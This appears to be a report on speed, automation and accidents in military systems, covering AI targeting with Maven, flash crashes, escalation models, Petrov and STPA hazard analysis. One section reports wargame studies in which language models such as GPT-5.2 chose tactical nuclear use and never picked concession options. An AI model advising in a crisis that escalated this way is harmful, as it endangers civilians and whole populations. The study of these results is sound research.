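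The department is making these claims about its own product. Stanley does not define either timeline, and the two figures presumably measure different stages. Readers cannot tell from either figure how long a person spent checking a target. "Seconds" could mean the time the software takes to find an object in drone footage, which would be harmless by itself, or the time from there to an approved strike, which would leave no time for a real check.

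The testimony came 75 days after 28 February, when the Navy was already firing Tomahawk missiles at Iran. Over that period, 13,000 targets works out to a rough average of 173 a day, or about one every eight minutes. If the strikes paused for part of that time, the pace while strikes were under way was higher.

Even when targets come eight minutes apart, each can get a longer review because many people can work at once. Reviewing 173 targets a day for two hours each would take about 43 people on eight-hour shifts. Maven has more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley, so a shortage of people seems a poor excuse for rushed reviews, though few of those users would be qualified to do them.

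According to Stanley, analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone video and switching between eight disconnected screens. Tired people working that way miss things, including civilians. Software that finds the relevant images and puts them on one screen could make the human check better as well as quicker. But everyone from a forward operator to the president can see the same picture, so a wrong entry may look like something many people have confirmed, much as one false track did among the Patriot batteries near Karbala.

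The argument now centres on the strike on a girls' school in Minab at the start of the war. The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) says that the United States attacked the school and killed at least 168 people, and that more than 160 members of Congress have demanded to know what caused the attack. The committee is a Quaker lobbying group that campaigns against military AI, and its statement is not the finding of an inquiry.

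Critics often mention the school and AI together. At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that AI gave the military an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things, as Nathan Lee (2026) reported for ABC News in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*. According to the same report, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand raised the deaths at the girls' school and said she had not heard Hegseth promise that AI would not make final targeting decisions. Her complaint about that missing assurance is not evidence that software selected the school.

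The cause matters because the possible explanations call for different remedies. An analyst or a program might have misread an image, a database might have held an old description of a building whose use had changed, or a weapon aimed at something else nearby might have missed. A longer review that included recent images could have caught either of the first two errors, but not the third. Until the cause is public, the strike gives strong reason to investigate the pace of targeting but is weak evidence about the effects of that pace.

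On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, held a hearing on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that day that witnesses had told Congress human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission had called the hearing to discuss trends and gaps in governance, so the warning was expert opinion, not a finding from an investigation into any strike.

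NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* quotes Representative Rob Wittman, who was confident that a human was in the loop during military strikes. Wittman and the witnesses could both be right, since a person can approve every strike without having the time or information to reject a bad one. It would be more useful to know how long each review takes, what the reviewer sees, and how often reviewers reject a proposal. If they almost never do, either the software is excellent or the review is a formality, and Congress would need to examine a sample of cases to find out which.

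Existing policy does not fit tools like Maven well. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons concerns how people decide on targets when they use those weapons, but Maven can influence a strike by an ordinary piloted aircraft. A House draft would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

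### Coupling imposed by physics and coupling chosen by commanders

Tight coupling can be imposed by circumstances or chosen. A crew under missile attack has only as much time as the missile's speed and distance allow, and no order from headquarters can give it more. A staff working through a list of buildings may also say that it has no time, but that is because somebody has decided how many targets to strike each day and how many people will check them.

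One way to tell them apart is to ask what an extra hour would cost.

| Target | Cost of waiting an hour | Source of the time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | The missile hits long before the hour is up | Physics |
| Mobile launcher in the open | It may fire or get away | The enemy, partly |
| Suspected fighter at home | He may leave, though he may return | Mostly the attacker's plan |
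| Headquarters building or bridge | Usually very little | The attacker's plan |

Mobile launchers are the best argument for fast planning. If a launcher can fire a missile every six hours, a two-hour delay allows an average of one-third of a launch, and a single missile could kill many people. A commander could reasonably accept a shorter review for launchers, but it would be a mistake to apply the same limit to every building on the target list merely because the same software handles both.

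An earlier choice can also lead to coupling that physical constraints then impose. On the Vincennes, the crew could not avoid the time pressure once the airliner was approaching, but much of it followed from the captain's earlier choice to race towards the Iranian boats.

Supporters of hyperwar would answer that an enemy who automates will set the pace of a war for both sides. This is a fair argument when the enemy's speed puts something at risk, as when a drone swarm can destroy a unit before the unit's commander has approved a response. It is less persuasive for fixed targets. Even if Iran had planned its own strikes twice as fast, a building in Minab would not have moved, and the Americans could have spent the same time finding out who was inside.

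The remedies differ too. Against a missile, a crew can gain time by detecting it farther away or by choosing the weapon's mode before the attack. A planning staff has simpler options, such as striking fewer targets a day or assigning more reviewers, and a commander can order either. The hardest case is in between, when each side speeds up only because it expects the other to do so. Physics doesn't force them to hurry, but neither side can safely slow down alone.

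## The 2010 stock-market crash and the fear of a flash war

If two armies automate because each expects the other to, their weapons may end up reacting to each other. Writers on autonomous weapons call the worst outcome a flash war, in which automated military systems react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. No such war has happened. The name and much of the argument come from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped push American share prices sharply down before they recovered, all in little more than half an hour.

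### Thirteen minutes of selling and a five-second pause

Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash and released their final findings almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages.

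The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 9,000 if that volume rose to 100,000.

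High-frequency traders, whose computers may hold a contract for only seconds, were among the first buyers. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. The regulators found that in one 14-second period before 2:45:28, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A contract adds to the volume every time it changes hands, so this trading raised the fund's selling target even though few new buyers had arrived.

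This could have happened without any program malfunctioning. Tying sales to volume is a common way to avoid swamping a market, and a trader who expects a price to fall has good reason to sell quickly. But each program's output became part of the other's input.

By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which had already been falling, was at one point down nearly 10 percent.

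At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had a safeguard called Stop Logic, which pauses trading when a chain of waiting orders would move the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then held an auction to set a new starting price. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

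The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out why the market was crashing, so it probably helped by changing the order of events. In normal trading, one sale lowers the price and can trigger the next sale before a buyer responds. During the pause, orders from both sides could build up before any of them affected the price.

But it stopped only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders in other markets made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Most prices had recovered by 3:08. New rules then required all US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Sudden moves still happened, and Scharre reports that exchanges triggered more than 1,000 such halts on one day in August 2015.

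### The dispute over what caused the crash

Researchers have disputed parts of the regulators' account, which treated the fund's sale as the trigger. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders for immediate sale at the prices buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen, two academics who studied the program's trades, found that about half its orders were for immediate sale at those prices. Other researchers found signs of unusual trading in the hours before the crash.

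In April 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market using automated orders. The CFTC's head of enforcement said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped create the conditions for the crash. Scharre concludes that several causes probably combined. If manipulation was one of them, the crash also shows that an enemy who knows how an automated system reacts can trigger that reaction on purpose.

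Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders behaved the same way during the crash as they had over the previous three days. They also found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The unchanged behaviour counts against the idea that the high-frequency traders' programs malfunctioned that afternoon. Testing those programs on an ordinary day might not have revealed any danger, since the same behaviour had done no obvious harm until a very large seller arrived.

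### One faulty server at Knight Capital

An automated system can also do great damage by itself. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the American trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the fault occurred.

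Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, and the missed server still had the Power Peg code. Power Peg broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted completed trades so that it would stop once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere without retesting the old code. When the signal arrived in 2012, the server kept sending orders without checking whether it had already bought or sold enough.

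The Phalanx on El Paso failed in a similar way in 1989, when it kept firing after destroying its target. Both systems repeated a correct action because the check that should have ended it did not work. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the server.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the losses before the market opened, when the system sent them 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the staff tried to find the fault without disconnecting the system. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well.

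Forty-five minutes is far longer than any of the ships' crews had. Knight's staff could have disconnected the system, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so. One account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that would automatically stop new orders. A supervisor with plenty of time can still fail to stop a system, or make the problem worse, if nobody has decided in advance what to do.

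### How two sensible rules can become unstable

Knight's fault lay in one firm's system. In a flash war, both systems could work as designed. A simple invented model shows why.

Suppose A and B each program their weapons to answer an attack with 10 percent more force than they have just received. A tests its system against an opponent that attacks once with one unit of force. The system replies with 1.1 units and stops, so the rule seems safe. But when B uses the same rule, every reply brings another:

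force of reply *n* = first attack × 1.1*ⁿ*

| Rule on both sides | 10th reply | 25th reply | 50th reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less force than the last attack | 0.35 units | 0.07 units | 0.005 units |
| 10% more force | 2.6 units | 10.8 units | 117 units |
| 10% more force, but never above 2 units | 2 units | 2 units | 2 units |

If the two sides follow different rules, the product of their response ratios determines whether the fighting grows or fades. When A replies with 20 percent more force than it received and B with 20 percent less, each full round multiplies the force by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the fighting slowly fades. If B replies with only 10 percent less, the product is 1.08 and the fighting grows. A cannot tell whether its own rule is safe without knowing B's, which B has good reason to keep secret.

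Two sides that both intend to reply with equal force will still escalate if each overestimates the last attack by 10 percent.

At two seconds per reply, the 25th reply comes after 50 seconds. If a person takes 10 minutes to approve each reply, the 25th comes after four hours and 10 minutes, and the first half-hour has only three replies, the largest of them 1.33 units. But the delay does not change how much each reply adds, so if the person always approves, the two sides reach the same level of violence later. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check the facts, change the rule or contact the other side.

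Delayed information can make things worse. If A attacks every four seconds but B's reports of those attacks arrive 20 seconds late, B will still have five old attacks to answer when A stops. A may mistake those replies for a new offensive.

If each reply is capped at two units, the force stops growing at the eighth reply, but the fighting continues at that level. Suppose A also limits itself to 10 units in total unless a person authorises more. It can make six attacks, but a seventh would exceed the limit. B answers the sixth and then has nothing left to answer, so A's limit alone ends the exchange. A real enemy might keep attacking anyway, so A would need a person ready to decide whether to lift the limit.

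### The flash-war argument

Scharre uses the 2010 crash to argue that conflict makes normal accidents more likely. Everyone operating a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but an army's systems face an enemy that hides its methods, sends false signals and leaves little time to respond. Designers who don't know how an enemy's weapons work cannot test how their own will interact with them.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, applied the argument to a military crisis in the journal *Survival* in 2017. They imagined two opposing swarms of autonomous weapons operating close together, each of which would have to respond almost at once or risk destruction. If one swarm's software misclassified a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, that swarm could attack, and the other would strike back.

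Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, separated the effects of speed from the effects of reduced human control in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. A country that fears losing a war very quickly may attack first, or let its machines fire earlier than it otherwise would. Even reliable weapons could create that fear, so the danger does not depend on a software fault.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect that both sides, believing speed wins, will move towards weapons that are always switched on. They think human operators would first become supervisors and then little more than people holding a kill switch, unless a treaty prevented it. They compare this to unarmed combat, in which fighters study each other before the first blow but must rely on trained reflexes afterwards. This suggests that people could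 keep a larger role before the shooting starts, though they expect even that role to shrink as AI improves.

### What the wargames have found

No real flash war has occurred, so researchers have used games to study how one might start. The RAND Corporation's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a well-known example, in which human players acted out a future crisis in East Asia where both sides had many autonomous weapons. The players changed the weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. Because this was a single exploratory game, it shows how such a crisis could unfold but not how likely it is.

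Later studies used language models as players, which let researchers run many more games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The most relevant result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games with no fixed end and every time in games with a deadline. This fits the idea that time pressure encourages escalation, but there were few games, and those with deadlines used different crisis scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. The deadlines were also measured in turns rather than seconds.

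Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. A model's move became all-out nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight concession options.

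*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested which conditions make war more likely. Four models played 320 games, 80 under each of four sets of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, 81.3 percent of those with more countries, and all of those in which players knew the game would last exactly 10 rounds. It broke out in only 42.5 percent of games in which players could communicate. The models differed greatly, and Claude Sonnet started no wars in the basic games or those with communication.

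Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single questions instead of long games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and wording, and repeated every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, though some threatened to use them in more than 20 percent. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

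These results seem to conflict with Payne's, in which each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of its games. Game length explains only part of the difference. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games that long. The rest of the difference could come from the opponent's provocations, the harsher scenarios or the different models.

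Small changes to the set-up can also change the results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) revisited an earlier experiment in which models ran eight countries through a 14-day crisis and tended to escalate. It found that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced the escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

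A repeated game can show that changing one condition, such as allowing communication, changes how particular models behave, but it cannot give the probability of a real war. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and newer models have since replaced those tested in all these studies. In the games with language models, the models acted as national leaders, not as the software that controls a missile battery, and they never had to react within seconds. These games are therefore better evidence about AI advice in a crisis than about two automated weapons firing at each other.

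### Fuel, distance and permission to fire

The most obvious objection to the flash-war argument is that weapons take time to travel. A computer can send an order to a stock exchange in a fraction of a second, but a cruise missile flying at 306 metres a second takes about 54 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. Even if both sides responded instantly, they would have time for a telephone call between attacks. But the missile covers 10 kilometres in only 33 seconds, so the danger is greatest where opposing forces are already close together, as ships and drones often are in a crisis.

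The automated exchange would also end when the ships ran out of missiles. If two ships had 90 missiles each and followed the 10-percent rule, starting with a single missile, they would nearly empty their launchers in about 30 moves. By then both ships could be sunk and both governments under pressure to retaliate. A flash war might thus be a very short battle followed by an ordinary war that people chose to fight, perhaps while mistaken about who had started it.

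The targets that weapons may attack matter as much as the weapons' speed. When a Phalanx shoots down a missile, it does no damage to the ship that fired the missile, so two ships with such guns would not keep provoking each other. The multiplier in the model applies to weapons that automatically strike back at the attacker. A navy can therefore automate its last defence against missiles without automating retaliation.

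States can also withhold permission to fire. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments make an automated nuclear exchange less likely, but they do not cover conventional weapons. A state might also relax its rules if it expected an attack within minutes.

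No flash war has happened so far, but that is only mildly reassuring. Ships have carried automatic guns for more than 40 years, but they mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, not at each other. Russia and Ukraine both use drones with onboard guidance, but they were already at war, so their experience is little evidence of whether such weapons could start one. The closest case in this report may be the F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot radar in 2003, though no automated system was set to fire back.

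### Who could call a halt

A stock exchange can stop everyone from trading at once, but in war, as Scharre points out, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". If one army pauses by itself, the other can use the pause to attack.

Falling share prices also tend to correct themselves, because buyers usually step in when a share becomes cheap enough and push the price back up. Heavy losses in a battle may persuade a government to stop, but they may also make it want revenge. The deaths of a ship's crew also cannot be reversed in the way that an exchange can cancel mistaken trades.

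In other respects, the comparison exaggerates the danger of war. Trading programs can make thousands of trades a second at almost no cost, whereas each attack uses up a weapon. Armies also have more reason than traders to hold something in reserve.

The Knight case makes the lack of a referee seem slightly less important. Knight was trading on stock exchanges that had safeguards, but it still lost a large sum because it had no working limit on its own orders. An army can set such limits without its enemy's agreement. In the simple model above, one side's limit was enough to end the exchange of attacks, though it would not be enough against an enemy determined to continue. Two governments could make a pause safer by agreeing in advance on a direct line between commanders and on what each would do after an accidental attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, communication reduced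 the number of wars but did not eliminate them, and it seems reasonable to expect the same with people.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He thought a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the computer system was new, so he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

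Petrov's case is the best-known example of a person who may have prevented a disaster by refusing to act on an alarm. The Soviets could have asked the Americans over a hotline that had existed since the 1960s but, as Scharre notes, the United States would hardly have admitted to a surprise attack, so the Soviets would have had little reason to believe a denial. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

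It is less clear that Petrov saved the world, as people often say he did. He did not control any missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack. Still, the danger was serious, because the period was tense and some Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn could be cover for a real strike.

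It helped Petrov to have a reason for doubt that did not come from the alarm system itself. The case does not prove that people make better decisions than machines, because a programmer could have written his reasoning into the software, for example by requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm any small attack. His reasoning could also have been wrong if the United States had launched only a few missiles.

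## Finding faults of timing and order before they cause harm

Petrov's doubt stopped a false alarm from going further, but no designer had planned for such doubt. Accident researchers disagree about whether anyone can reliably prevent such failures in complex, fast systems. Depending on who is right, armies should give up some weapons, train crews better, redesign the equipment or change how they buy software.

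### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow thinks normal accidents are inevitable because designs, equipment, procedures and operators can all fail, and the alarms and backups that engineers add cannot cover every combination of small failures. In *Accidents, Normal*, he concludes that societies should abandon, scale back or redesign complex, tightly coupled systems if one accident could kill hundreds of people.

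The Phalanx rounds that hit Missouri in 1991 fit this account well, since they resulted from two sensible precautions. But Perrow accepts that some disasters in complex systems, including the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, resulted from large mistakes and could have been avoided.

This makes the theory hard to test. If investigators find a serious mistake, the accident doesn't count as "normal", and a long safe record is weak evidence against the theory because normal accidents are rare. An accident can also be inevitable without being likely soon. A system with a one-in-ten chance of an accident each year has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one in 50 years. With a one-in-1,000 chance each year, the figure is about 5 percent. Both systems will eventually have an accident, but a navy might reasonably keep the safer one.

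Perrow's dilemma about command is that tight coupling requires central control while complexity requires local judgement. Patriot operations illustrate the problem. In 2003, an isolated Patriot crew with authority to fire shot down a Tornado. After a later shootdown, the Air Force required crews to get its permission before every shot, which would often have come too late against a ballistic missile.

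John Borrie applied this kind of accident theory to weapons at a United Nations meeting in 2014. UNIDIR developed the argument in a 2016 paper, noting that safety competes with other military aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and may not want a predictable weapon because the enemy could counter it.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, identifies two conditions that can make AI accidents easier to manage: people have time to catch an error before it does harm, and everyone involved wants the system to work safely. He thinks neither condition holds in battle. He is right that the enemy does not want the system to work safely, but his claim about time is too broad, because staff checking a list of fixed targets often have hours. Maas also notes that operators of an opaque system may not recognise a near miss, so they cannot learn from it.

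### Aircraft carriers as a counter-example

Other researchers have looked for organisations that run dangerous technology with few disasters. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and their colleagues studied two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and fire crews, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited the good records to shared safety goals, constant training, learning from near misses, and backups. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing jet, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Researchers have also praised the safety record of the US Navy's nuclear submarines.

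An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command but lets people on the spot act in an emergency. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this only appears to resolve Perrow's dilemma, because the systems studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct mistakes. The researchers who studied carriers visited in peacetime, when a carrier could delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. These systems' good records therefore fit Perrow's theory.

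They also criticise an early definition, under which an organisation qualified if it could have failed disastrously tens of thousands of times but did not. An activity that could go wrong at any second has 86,400 chances to do so each day, so an organisation with one fatal accident a day would qualify. Accident rates for the same activity would be a better comparison, and by that measure carrier landings are fairly dangerous.

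The sailor's power to abort a landing does not transfer easily to air defence. The sailor can only stop a landing, and the pilot can usually fly round and try again. Stopping an engagement may save a friendly jet, but it may also let a missile hit the ship.

Gettysburg is a difficult case for the high-reliability researchers because the cruiser belonged to a carrier's own strike group. They could reply that the group lacked the habits they recommend, since it had trained too little and people did not speak up firmly enough. This is fair, but if an organisation stops counting as highly reliable once it has an accident, no accident could count against the theory. Their advice about training still seems sound, though it would have done little at Dhahran, where the crew could not have noticed the clock error however alert they were.

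### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one remedy, adding backups. They agree that backups can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can instead remove a hazard, separate parts that affect each other, or add an interlock that prevents a dangerous combination of actions. They do not have to foresee every accident, since a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever caused it to sink.

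One objection to the high-reliability researchers is that reliability and safety are different. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but reliable parts can still cause an accident together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident involving Navy aircraft that were carrying missiles from one place to another. One pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, as designed, switched to a missile in a better position and fired that one, which was live. No part had failed, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

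Leveson and Perrow disagree less than it first appears, since Perrow also recommended redesigning systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled. The optimism of Leveson's group is easier to justify for a factory than for a ship under attack, because engineers can slow down a chemical process but not an enemy's missile. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineering cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The argument continues, and a paper listed by MIT in January 2026 contrasts the two approaches in healthcare.

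### Mistakes made years before the engagement

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both start too late, when a weapon is already in service. He blames many military software accidents on "waterfall" development, in which a contractor settles the requirements, then designs, builds and tests the product. This is also a fault of order, though one that unfolds over years, because users give most of their feedback near the end, when changes are slow and expensive.

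His best evidence concerns the Aegis system on Vincennes. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued for a display that would show how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War. Aegis went to sea without the display, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, either mentally or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the written requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours.

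Not all of this criticism comes from hindsight. Government auditors finished their interviews in March 1988, four months before the shootdown, and reported many limitations in the Aegis tests. Crews in those tests could also work out roughly where and when a threat would appear.

Ding makes the same argument about the destroyer John S. McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship had touch-screen steering, and the Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. When the Navy asked crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. He contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A US Air Force software unit had developed the flight-planning tool with constant feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded the tool, the unit fixed it within 12 hours.

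Ding also traces the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to waterfall development, which brings the cases to three accidents and one success, a small sample. Perrow complains that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking whether the same conditions exist where nothing went wrong. The complaint applies here, because waterfall development has presumably also produced military software that works. Ding notes that the Kabul success covers a single mission, and that engineers would have struggled to discover the Patriot's false tracks during development. A climb indicator also would not have helped a sailor on Vincennes who had called up the wrong aircraft. But Ding's explanation is the best available for Dhahran, because the engineers did not know how long crews would leave the system running.

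### Hazard analysis with STPA

Leveson's method for finding such faults in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and computers give commands, receive feedback and have to keep a system within safe limits. In an imaginary example, a ship's computer engages targets in automatic mode, and an operator can stop it.

The analysis begins with the losses that the navy wants to prevent. Here they are deaths or damage aboard the ship, and deaths among friendly forces or civilians elsewhere. The engineers then list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

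- H-1: An attacking missile gets past the last point at which the ship can stop it.
- H-2: The ship's weapons endanger people who are not attacking it.

"Radar failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. If engineers start with the causes they already know, they may overlook others. Reversing a hazard gives a rule for the whole system, for example that the ship's weapons must not endanger people who are not attacking it.

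Next, the engineers draw the control structure, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The operator can order the computer to hold fire, and the computer can order the launcher to engage. Radar data and IFF replies go up to the computer, which shows the operator its tracks and its next target. The engineers also write down the information each controller must have about the situation to act correctly, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. The drawing alone can expose a fault, such as an operator who is supposed to stop mistaken engagements but cannot see which track the computer will engage next.

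The engineers then go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways:

- Nobody gives the command when the system needs it.
- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

The last applies only to commands that stay in force for a time. Each entry must describe the actual situation. "The computer engages a friendly aircraft" is a valid entry, but the computer's misclassification of the aircraft as hostile is a cause, which comes later in the analysis.

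### "Engage" and "hold fire"

On the imaginary ship, "engage" starts an attack on one track and keeps it going until the target is destroyed or someone cancels the command. "Hold fire" blocks launches at one track until the operator lifts the order, and aborts any interceptor already flying towards that track if that is still possible. Reversing each unsafe command gives a safety constraint.

The computer's command to engage:

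| Fault | Unsafe situation | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A missile is attacking and the computer does not engage it | H-1 | Engage every attacking missile unless a hold-fire order covers it |
| Wrongly given | The computer engages a friendly or civilian aircraft | H-2 | Never engage a friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Too early | The computer engages while a friendly aircraft's IFF reply is still on its way | H-2 | Allow the full reply time after each query |
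| Too late | The interceptor can no longer meet the missile in time | H-1 | Launch within the time budget |
| Out of order | The radar loses and regains a friendly aircraft, and the computer engages before querying it again | H-2 | Check the identity of every regained track before engaging |
| Stopped too soon | Guidance ends before the interceptor reaches the missile | H-1 | Guide the interceptor until the engagement ends or someone orders hold fire |
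| Kept up too long | Firing continues at falling wreckage with another ship behind it | H-2 | Stop firing once the target is no longer a threat |

The operator's command to hold fire:

| Fault | Unsafe situation | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The computer engages a friendly aircraft and the operator does not stop it | H-2 | Order hold fire whenever the computer selects a friendly or civilian aircraft |
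| Wrongly given | The operator holds fire on an attacking missile | H-1 | Never hold fire on an attacking missile |
| Too early | The operator holds fire while the radar still shows a friendly aircraft and a missile behind it as one track | H-1 | Separate the two objects before applying the order |
| Too late | Nobody can abort the interceptor any more | H-2 | Make the order take effect before the last moment for an abort |
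| Out of order | The order reaches the launcher before the "engage" command it should cancel, which then overrides it | H-2 | Make the order block later "engage" commands for that track |
| Stopped too soon | The operator lifts the order while the aircraft is still in range and wrongly labelled | H-2 | Keep the order until the aircraft is out of range or correctly labelled |
| Kept up too long | The aircraft lands, and a missile receives its old track number with the order still attached | H-1 | Cancel the order when its track ends |

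Several entries resemble real events, such as El Paso's second burst at a falling drone and the reused track number near Vincennes. Anyone who fills in the tables today can draw on those accidents, so the resemblance does not prove that STPA would have found the faults beforehand.

Most of the constraints look obvious individually, but comparing them shows where they conflict. The invented ship from earlier, for example, detects an object 24 kilometres away and must stop it at least three kilometres out. Establishing a track takes 15 seconds, the IFF query takes 10 and the launch takes 10, for a total of 35 seconds. If the object flies at 300 metres a second, the time budget is 65 seconds, which leaves the operator 30 seconds to order hold fire.

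If the object flies at 600 metres a second, the budget falls to 30 seconds. The computer can no longer wait the full time for an IFF reply and still launch in time, even with no operator involved. Detecting the object three kilometres further out would add the missing five seconds but leave no time for an operator. The designers could also have the computer send the query while it is still establishing the track.

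### Why a command might go wrong

In the last step, the engineers work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes. If the operator orders hold fire too late, the warning may have been late, wrong or missing, the operator may have been busy with another track, or the procedures may not specify who is allowed to give the order. Thomas (2017), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, also lists conflicting commands from different controllers, as when an officer orders the launcher to fire while the operator is trying to stop it.

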